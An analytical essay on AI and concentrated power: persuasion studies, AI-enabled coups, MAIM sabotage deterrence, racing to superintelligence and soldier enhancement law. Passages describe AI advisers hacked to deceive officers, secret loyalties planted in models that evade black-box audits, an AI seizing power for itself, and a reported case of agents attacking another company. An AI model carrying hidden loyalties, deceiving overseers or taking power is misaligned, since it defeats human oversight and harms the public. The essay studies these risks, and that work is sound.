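Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The conversations also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

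These results are far from showing that AI can give someone political control. The participants had agreed to take part for pay, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A voter can ignore the message, ask a friend or listen to a rival campaign that uses the same AI. Moving someone a few points on a scale may not change their vote, let alone persuade them to accept the end of elections. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if every campaign has equally good AI, the companies that supply it could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

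Coup plotters might need to deceive only a few thousand officers for a few hours. In another Forethought scenario, they hack an AI adviser that most military staff rely on and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. Officers who believe this have little reason to resist, but experiments on policy opinions cannot show whether officers would believe it.

### Malevolent leaders and permanent rule

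Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They fear that such people could use advanced AI or brain emulation to do even more harm, including causing suffering on a vast scale. Their worry fits with Forethought's, since loyal machines would carry out cruel orders that people might refuse.

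Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests for malevolence that people cannot manipulate. Such tests would be hard to design. The later essay *What is malevolence?* explains that malevolent traits lie on a continuum and are compatible with moral convictions, so a dangerous leader may sincerely believe in a cause. A test would also be tempting to misuse, since whoever ran it could declare opponents unfit for office.

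80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) observes that totalitarian regimes rarely last more than a few decades, and that internal resistance, war or a struggle over the succession usually brings them down. AI could in principle counter all three threats. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could prevent resistance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could use AI systems, which do not die, to keep a regime's aims unchanged. War would remain a danger unless the regime also dominated every other state.

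If AI had an even chance of removing each of these threats, and the chances were independent, it would remove all three only one time in eight. They are probably not independent, because a regime with AI good enough to defeat foreign armies would probably also be good at suppressing resistance. Even so, *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because such a regime would require several unlikely steps. Martin also thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely than permanent worldwide rule. A regime that lasted a century would require far fewer things to go right, and it would still be a disaster for the people living under it.

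### Reasons it might not work

Most countries have several centres of power, including courts, regional governments, the armed forces and large companies. If several of them have strong AI, they can use it to detect and resist a plot to seize power. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater when one AI project is far ahead of the rest, but doubts that competition alone would remove it. Rivals would have to notice the plot in time and be willing to act, and some might prefer to join the likely winner.

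A government also depends on physical work. Software can write decrees, but people still have to drive the trains and repair the power lines, and a general strike could make the country ungovernable. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Its most dramatic scenario, in which a company head has his factories build an army of tiny drones, avoids this obstacle by assuming that AI produces years of inventions in a few months. If software improves much faster than robots, plotters will need human troops and workers for longer.

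Leaks are a serious obstacle to any conspiracy that employs many people. Suppose each member has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it. A group of ten would keep the secret about 95% of the time, but a group of 1,000 would do so less than 1% of the time. While it takes a large team to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, an executive who ordered one would run an enormous risk of exposure. That risk would fall if the company could replace its engineers with AI.

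Institutions may also adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Openly or secretly loyal systems are dangerous only once armies and governments rely on them, and armies usually test weapons for years. War or another emergency could shorten that testing. The Pentagon's quick change of AI suppliers in 2026 also suggests that software can spread through a military faster than robots could.

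The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters could not easily use people to supervise the AI during the takeover, so an AI with its own aims might seize power for itself. This worry is more than theoretical, since OpenAI failed to notice in July that its agents were attacking another company. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and leave everyone worse off.

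### Which remedies would bind a government

Forethought wants rules for the lawful use of AI in place before AI can substantially help a coup. Developers would train models to obey the law and refuse to plant hidden loyalties. Governments would not use AI for partisan ends. They would buy military systems from several suppliers and make sure no one person could command enough of those systems to stage a coup.

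It also recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's internal workings, training data and code. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted narrow loyalties of this kind in small test models. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed them, but checks of the training data picked out planted examples.

The last part of the plan is to share access, so that no small group has the best AI to itself. Forethought would make AI that is good at political strategy public where possible, or at least give it to auditors, company staff and legislators from every party. AI that is good at hacking would go first to the people who defend important networks. Weapons design would stay secret, but several government bodies would oversee it.

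A government can repeal its own guidelines at any time. Laws are stronger, but they depend on courts and legislatures, which a president staging a coup would try to get rid of. Forethought says a supplier's contract is harder for a government to change on its own, but the Pentagon dispute showed that the government can buy from someone else. Contract terms would bind it only if every capable supplier insisted on them and the government could not build its own models. Audits can reveal a hidden loyalty, but they can't force anyone to act on the finding, and a government that ran the only leading AI project could exclude outside auditors on security grounds.

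Dividing control of weapons would probably be the best way to constrain a government. If robot units answer to different officers and run on different suppliers' software, a president can't take command of them all just by rewriting a rule, and needs the cooperation of people who would lose power by giving it. Sharing access to AI can work in a similar way, but only if those who have access can keep using it without the government's permission. A legislator who uses a model through a company's servers may lose access overnight. A copy of the model's weights is much harder to take away, but it could also help someone build a biological weapon. Forethought therefore recommends giving dangerous systems to a limited number of trusted bodies. This protects against a coup only as long as those bodies remain independent of the government.

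## Superintelligence as a decisive weapon between states

Some strategists think superintelligence could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, so that it no longer had to fear foreign armies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead in technology and other resources that would let one government, company or alliance dominate the world. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, define it in military terms, as an advantage so large that even states with nuclear weapons could not put up significant resistance.

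No country has passed that test. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe throughout.

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mainly on how fast AI improved after reaching human level. Competitors would have time to copy the leader if the next stage took decades, but if it took weeks, the leader might complete it before anyone else had properly started.

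### How a small lead could grow

AI agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If agents did all of this work, each generation could design a better successor without waiting for people. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and consider it the most plausible route to dominance.

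Wildeford and Delaney estimated in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI. At the present pace of research, a lead that short would rarely decide a war. But William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI and governments do not agree to slow down. At that pace, ten times the usual one, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. At a hundred times the usual pace, it would equal fifty years, roughly the time between the biplanes of 1918 and the intercontinental missiles of 1968. These figures assume that the trailing country's research does not speed up as well.

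The follower might also steal the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely take the weights of an American model if it wanted to. Stealing the model would not give China the chips to run it at the same scale, but it could cut a lead of years to months.

A country that leads in ideas also has to turn them into equipment. An AI system might invent a superb drone swarm in an afternoon, but the army would still need factories, spare parts and trained crews, and would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. A country with slow procurement could waste much of its advantage.

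Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability to keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any single weapon. The greatest obstacle to domination is nuclear retaliation. A state has a secure second strike if, after being attacked, it would still have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. To dominate such a state, a rival would have to find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, intercept nearly all its missiles, or disable the networks its leaders use to order a launch.

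### Fearon's countermeasures

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of these routes would work. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons changed the contest between states. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it stop the North Korean weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

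A disarming first strike would have to destroy every submarine, lorry-mounted missile, bomber and buried store almost at once. Suppose a country has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker wants to be 99% sure of destroying them all. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, each needs a 99.995% chance of success, or about one failure in 20,000. Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon adds that the defender could deploy more decoys, and that submarines could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal if AI made them easy to find in the oceans.

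The arithmetic is less reassuring if one software flaw could disable many of the weapons at once. Cyberattack is therefore the most worrying of the routes. Fearon proposes keeping nuclear systems physically separate from other networks and using printed tables of random codes as well as strong encryption. He also expects the damage from a cyberattack to be temporary, so the attacker would still need bombs or a change of government to make it permanent.

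Fearon points out that attackers could get past missile defences with weapons that change course unpredictably and decoys that overwhelm the sensors. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a government from smuggling in small nuclear devices, as smugglers do with huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, or from releasing underwater drones near a port. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel very long distances.

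These countermeasures would preserve deterrence but create new dangers. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, and nobody could recall a missile that needs no contact after launch. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would be costly and dangerous. He thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned first strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

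Fearon's argument is more reassuring about a country's survival than about its lesser interests. He writes that conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, so the side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. Few governments would risk their cities over marginal territory. Better targeting could therefore help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. However, Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground.

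Fearon has no countermeasure against an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal. He replies that nuclear weapons would hardly be the main problem in that case, and that policy cannot be based on unlimited imagined powers. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The objection is fair, but it gives no estimate of how likely such abilities are. Fearon's countermeasures are persuasive against a more capable version of today's technology, but much weaker against a mind as far beyond ours as the one Bostrom had in mind.

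### Attacking before a rival succeeds

If a government believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may want to attack first. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that has not yet developed, whereas a pre-emptive attack is a response to an enemy who seems about to strike.

Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. The American proposal for such control, the Baruch Plan, failed. Russell expected that a later war, with bombs on both sides, would be far worse. He later denied having supported such pressure, then admitted it, and by 1958 he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

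The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the nuclear war Russell predicted has so far not happened. His proposal would have created a real risk of immediate war in order to prevent that later one. The absence of that war does not prove him wrong, because deterrence may have succeeded partly by luck, and Rendall and colleagues consider its eventual failure close to certain. But a government considering an attack on an AI project would be relying on a similar forecast, and it would know even less about the weapon.

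Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same Perry World House collection that AI removes some of the protections of the Cold War. The superpowers had years to develop a theory of deterrence, set up hotlines and negotiate. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, so a leader might feel forced to strike on incomplete information.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why leaders might hold back. Many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar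 risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself explosively. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most obvious place for such fears to worsen an existing dispute.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that states would be driven to sabotage any rival that tried to win dominance through AI, and that governments could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. It called this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate.

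The argument is that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Even if it did, the Americans might lose control of the system, which would threaten both Russia and America's allies. A rival therefore has a motive to disrupt the project whether it expects the Americans to keep control or lose it.

The possible responses form a ladder, from the least to the most violent:

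1. Spies find out how far the rival has got.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage a training run.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power and cooling they need.
4. Armed forces physically attack the data centres.

A government that starts near the bottom can show that it is serious while leaving time to negotiate. Under the strategy, states should therefore explain in advance which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They should also build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and gradually add inspections and other verification.

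Under MAIM, a country acts before its rival has attacked anyone, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD, because by the time a superintelligence is in use it may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison explains the mechanism but makes it look more likely to succeed than it is, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

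The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups. Competitiveness means building up a country's own economic and military strength in AI, for instance by making chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off supplies. Both parts have attracted much less criticism than the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, support both.

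### When sabotage pays

A simplified calculation shows what the disagreement over MAIM is about. Sabotage is worth its cost to a state if

q × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the rival's project succeeds and proves decisive, L is the loss the state would then suffer, q is the chance that sabotage prevents that loss, and c is the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and L is 100 in every row.

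| Situation | q | p | Expected benefit | c | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data centre | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Hardened data centre | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Exposed, but the project looks less promising | 0.5 | 0.08 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Exposed, with a 2% chance of a war that costs 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | 25 | No |

Hardening the data centre reverses the decision even though the threat is unchanged. With p at 0.3 and c at 5, sabotage is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above one in six. In the last row, a small risk of war adds 20 to the cost, so even sabotage that was certain to work would bring a net gain of only 5.

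The formula leaves out delay. Saboteurs who destroy a data centre may set the project back a year without ending it. The state would then have to decide again whether to sabotage the project, which would probably be better protected.

### Recognising the danger in time

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence normally requires a clear red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI, where a developer can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

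Small differences of judgement could also lead to opposite decisions. With an exposed data centre and c at 5, sabotage is the better choice once p exceeds 10%. An analyst who puts p at 8% would advise waiting, while one who puts it at 12% would advise an attack, and there is no existing way to tell which of them is right.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* did name a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies.

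Ambiguity works in that case partly because everyone would notice if the power grid failed. Automated research is harder to notice because it takes place inside a company's computers. It also develops gradually, as AI takes over more of the engineering, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had become "fully autonomous". The proposed line is clear in extreme cases but not in the intermediate ones, where a government would have to decide whether it had been crossed.

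Abecassis thinks the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. An earlier line gives rivals more time to react, but it also means threatening a project that is further from being dangerous.

Michael Mazarr of RAND is more worried about the effects of the monitoring itself. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats a warning from an earlier critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that rivals would study each other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a mistaken attack, but say any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They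 argue that MAIM reduces it by encouraging states to exchange information and permit inspections.

Their reply is right about where the fear comes from but less convincing about the doctrine's effect, since a state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres. Inspections would help, but a potential attacker would also learn from them exactly where to strike.

### Dispersed targets and escalation

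At present, the most advanced AI projects are easy to find because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They conclude that protecting a project against these threats would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind.

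Wildeford and Delaney think this weakness may not last. Developers could train a model across many sites, move the work after an attack or build bunkers for military projects. Mazarr already counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country, too many for the other to destroy without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require complete destruction, however, because ruining one crucial training run might be enough. Which view is more accurate depends on how much of the most advanced work stays in a few places.

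A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, distinguished the fact that large AI projects are vulnerable now from the recommendation that governments keep them vulnerable as the technology changes, for instance by agreeing to concentrate their computers in a few places. A country that followed this recommendation would have to leave its most valuable technology open to attack by its main rival and persuade its voters that this made them safer.

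Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than sabotage American projects. The United States could encourage that choice by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

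Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once security officials understand what is at stake. Today people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that people may eventually see an attempt at dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. This has some historical support, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a new norm helps only if both sides accept it before the first attack. Until they do, the country under attack will probably see sabotage as an act of war.

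Secret sabotage, unlike a missile strike, can also be confused with an accident. Training runs can fail for ordinary technical reasons, so an engineer may mistake sabotage for a fault, and then nobody receives a warning. An engineer may also mistake a fault for sabotage, and a government may then retaliate against an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, because the risk of losing the project itself deters. That is true when a state is deciding whether to start a project, but the less severe steps in an escalation can serve as warnings only if the other side knows who took them.

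### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The threat of sabotage may not deter states, even if the sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state loses its project whether it halts under threat or is successfully sabotaged. If sabotage works half the time, a state that continues keeps half the chance of winning that it would give up by stopping. Continuing therefore looks like the better choice, apart from the financial cost.

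Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a determined rival. It forces the rival to spend on protection, slows the project down and may push the rival towards less alarming methods than fully automated research. If the rival hardens its data centres and refuses all talks, other states will at least have learned what it intends. They also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected punishments to grow more severe.

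The last claim is the most important because it adds a penalty beyond the loss of the project. But it also makes MAIM depend on the threat of a wider conflict, which its critics find hard to believe between nuclear powers. MAIM is stronger as a way to slow a race and get rivals to negotiate than as a guarantee that nobody will build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they hope it will hold for "some years" until states can agree on something better.

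Mazarr would rather drop the threat. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep their AI roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. Under his plan, countries would hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure, which they would avoid doing under MAIM.

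This disagreement stems from different forecasts of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly and through many small steps, with gains in biology or strategy taking years to matter, so no single moment would give one country control of the rest. If he is right, a preventive attack would be pointless as well as dangerous. If progress is sudden, however, well-protected data centres would make it harder to stop a state that broke its promise. Mazarr concedes his view could change if a single profound threshold appeared. Governments may have to choose between the two policies before they know which forecast is correct.

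### Racing and its three risks

Some strategists would race to build the technology first instead of threatening sabotage or accepting limits. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the fullest case for racing in June of that year.

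The strongest form of the case starts from the fact that one country's restraint does not bind another. If superintelligence is possible, better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware, and no treaty will stop every government and company for ever. Who builds it first then matters a great deal. A dictatorship with superintelligence might be able to rule permanently, while a democracy with a clear lead could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

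A lead could also give a state time to work on safety. If the United States were eighteen months ahead, it could spend a year checking that its systems pursue the goals their makers intended, and still finish first. With a lead of two months, it would have to choose between doing those checks and finishing first. On this view, racing early makes caution possible later. Sarah Kreps, in a chapter for Perry World House, also argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

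Rendall and colleagues answer that a race carries three risks. First, the United States could lose it. Second, the race could start a war, because it would speed up the automation of the armed forces, leave each side unsure of the other's strength and make both fear a sudden shift in the balance of power. Third, people could lose control of superintelligence, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

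The risk of losing control is the strongest objection to racing, because it lowers the value of winning. If each side believes that coming second means subjugation, each may accept a substantial chance of disaster to avoid it, and will be tempted to cut time-consuming safety work. The lead Aschenbrenner describes helps only if the leading state actually pauses to use it for that work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

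They also question whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work as foreign policy. China would have to refrain from launching a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence, and then either accept American rules or be disarmed with tolerable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home, and Forethought's coup scenarios begin with this kind of concentration of power.

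The case for racing also assumes that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of this in what China says and does in public, and blame much of the talk of a race on American companies that stand to gain from it. Public behaviour is limited evidence about a project that a government would want to conceal. But if China is not racing, an American effort to get there first could persuade it to start.

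Neither Rendall and colleagues nor the advocates of racing have a reliable way to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues concede that states might not accept the monitoring a moratorium needs, and that better algorithms could eventually defeat controls on hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research, which needs little trust because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for keeping AI under control would be riskier to share, since a system that reliably obeys its owner is also a better weapon.

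## Soldiers with enhanced bodies and brains

Armies gave their soldiers stimulants long before they had AI. In the Second World War, German troops took methamphetamine, and British and American forces issued amphetamine. American soldiers took amphetamines again in Vietnam, particularly on long patrols. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) includes an earlier example from the American Civil War, when the Union cut off the South's coffee and tea to deprive it of caffeine.

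*Soldier enhancement ethical risks and opportunities* (Beard, Galliott and Lynch, 2016) presents military enhancement as a rival to replacing soldiers with machines, because it tries to improve people instead. Enhanced soldiers can still refuse orders, and the hardest legal questions arise if an army could take that ability away.

Lin and colleagues define an enhancement as any medical or biological intervention that improves performance beyond what health requires. A pill that keeps a healthy pilot awake is an enhancement, but a vaccine usually isn't, because it keeps a soldier healthy. The same drug can be a treatment for one person and an enhancement for another.

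### What the drugs and devices can do

Stimulants mainly postpone the effects of fatigue. Amphetamine improves alertness much more in a pilot who has been awake for thirty hours than in a well-rested one. The drugs can also impair judgement and cause addiction. Lin and colleagues noted that for these reasons the Danish military did not give amphetamine to its combat troops, although American pilots took it as "go pills".

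Modafinil, originally a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, looked like a safer alternative. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, reported that the American and French armed forces had approved it, and that Britain and Canada had investigated it. In pooled trials on rested, healthy adults, modafinil improved mental performance by only about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. Its military value is in keeping tired people closer to their normal ability.

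Brain stimulation, which sends weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull, has produced less consistent results. Some experiments found that it helped people learn to spot hidden threats in pictures, but the effects vary between people and laboratories. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has also funded research on magnetic and light therapies that might keep soldiers awake.

A brain-computer interface picks up electrical signals from the brain, and a computer turns them into commands for a device. Most present uses help disabled people control artificial limbs. According to Moulin's *No More Humans?*, DARPA confirmed in September 2018 that a person with an experimental interface had commanded several simulated jets at once. The demonstration advanced the technology, but it did not show that the person flew better than someone with a joystick would have, or that the system would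 work in a moving aircraft under fire.

The largest measured benefit came from a simpler task. DARPA's threat warning system used cameras and software to find possible threats, then quickly showed the pictures to a soldier wearing a cap of sensors, which detected the brain's response to anything suspicious, even if the soldier did not consciously notice it. DARPA reported in 2012 that the cameras and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the soldier cut this to five, and the system still found 91% of the targets. These are the developer's own figures, and much of the improvement may have come simply from having a person look at the pictures.

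The better brain interfaces require surgery, which is a major obstacle to their use. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) explains that electrodes inside the brain or under the scalp pick up much clearer signals than sensors outside the head. A paralysed patient may accept an operation to regain some movement, but a healthy soldier has much less reason to. DARPA therefore set up N3, a programme for non-surgical interfaces, and in 2019 chose six research teams to pursue different approaches. It hoped that able-bodied soldiers would eventually use such devices to control swarms of drones. As of 2025, Koecke said only that research "may eventually allow" weapons to be controlled at the speed of thought.

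Forecasts in this field have often been too optimistic. CERL's *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* (2023) describes a cycle of boom and bust, and Future Combat Systems, a large American programme that included enhancement drugs and exoskeletons, lasted only from 2003 to 2009. Shereshevsky's *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* (2021) predicted that enhanced soldiers would be deployed soon. Koecke cites projections that combinations of people and machines will dominate military systems by the early 2030s, which is very soon for a technology still used mainly by patients.

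### The American claim about "brain-control weaponry"

On 16 December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. It alleged that they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The defence publication Janes noted that the department did not elaborate.

The phrase could mean weapons that people control with their brains or weapons that control other people's brains. A senior American official told the Financial Times, in remarks that the Indian research centre CCAS repeated, that China was trying to develop military uses of gene editing, performance enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. This fits the first meaning better, and much of it resembles what DARPA has funded for years.

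The public evidence for a weapon is thin. The department described no device, test or victim, and by calling the weapons "purported" it left open whether they existed. Akin Gump's *Prominent Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences is Added to Export Control* (2021) lists the institutes, including those for radiation medicine, basic medicine and hygiene. Institutes with such names could be hiding weapons research, but an ordinary military medical service would probably have them too. American officials may have had secret evidence, and they don't have to prove their case in public to restrict exports.

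By 2025 there was better support for the more modest claim that countries were researching brain-computer interfaces. Koecke cites reports of such research in China, Russia and France, and writes that the United States was considering export controls on the technology. This evidence does not show that any of these countries can control an enemy's mind.

### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy.

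Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner explain the three terms roughly as follows:

- a weapon is something used in combat that can injure or kill people or damage objects;
- a means of warfare includes weapons, but also the systems and equipment that an army uses directly to deliver force;
- a method of warfare is the way an army fights, from general kinds of operation, such as bombing, to particular tactics.

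Article 36 applies only to weapons, means of warfare and methods of warfare. A rifle is a weapon, the aircraft that carries a bomb is part of a means of warfare, and bombing at night is a method. If a new pill or implant fits none of these categories, Article 36 does not apply to it, although other laws still do.

Governments also define "means" differently, as Moulin points out.

| Country | What counts as a means of warfare |
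|---|---|
| United States | Weapons together with the equipment, services and personnel needed to operate them |
| Germany | Instruments that are not weapons themselves but affect offensive or defensive capacities |
| France | Weapons, projectiles and substances |
| United Kingdom | The same as weapons |

An implant that let a soldier steer an armed drone would probably need a weapons review under the first two definitions, but perhaps not under the last two. The American wording already includes "personnel", so even the crew of an ordinary tank is arguably part of a means of warfare, and being described that way is less degrading than it sounds. Moulin raises the possibility that the rules could differ from country to country, though Israel has suggested that brain-machine interfaces might undergo weapons review.

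### Whether a person can be a weapon

Lin and colleagues suggest that every soldier is a weapon. Armies have long used dogs, elephants and other animals in war. If an army sent a rhinoceros into a city, people would have good reason to ask whether it could tell a soldier from a child, and the same question arises for robots. A long series of cyborgs, each with one more mechanical part than the last, connects an ordinary person to a robot, and nobody can say exactly where in the series the person becomes a weapon. Lin and colleagues argue that it would be simpler to treat humans as weapons from the start.

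They concede that a missing boundary does not settle the matter, since people can tell a bald man from one with a full head of hair without agreeing on how many hairs make the difference. This concession weakens their case considerably. People can also tell a soldier from a rhinoceros without counting mechanical parts, because a soldier can understand an order, judge that it is illegal and stand trial for obeying it.

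The legal scholars Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja, whom Moulin quotes, base their answer on that difference. They argue that an enhanced soldier who keeps "the ability to exercise free will" is not a weapon, whatever drugs he has taken, and that treating a moral agent as an instrument would distort the accepted meaning of the law. But if an enhancement erased that agency and turned the soldier into an automaton or "a remotely controlled biological avatar", they accept that he could be called a weapon.

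Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner reach a similar conclusion by separating the person from the technology. An artificial arm with a built-in gun is a weapon, but its owner is not. This distinction works well for removable equipment but is less useful for a drug that changes how someone thinks, because there is no separate object left to examine.

Lin and colleagues also argue that some enhancements might fall under the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty does not define "biological agent", and it does not require an agent to be microscopic or to harm the enemy directly. Anabolic steroids are biological substances, and an army could give them to soldiers for the hostile purpose of fighting better. Lin and colleagues want the treaty to exclude such enhancements explicitly if it is not meant to cover them.

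Chircop and Liivoja reject this reading, and their argument is stronger. The treaty's preamble refers to weapons of mass destruction whose use would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", a description that hardly fits a strong soldier. If the treaty banned anything biological that helped soldiers fight, it would also ban food. Lin and colleagues do show that the wording is loose, though. In 2026 Mahaseth, in *Means Methods and Machines Classifying Tech Enabled Terror Under IHL and ICL*, was still examining how the convention and Article 36 apply when an instrument is partly human.

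### A pilot on a stimulant

A pilot who takes amphetamine before a long flight is not a weapon under either Chircop and Liivoja's test or Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner's. He keeps his agency, and the pill does not injure the enemy. The pill isn't a means of warfare under most definitions either, though the German wording is broad enough to make this debatable.

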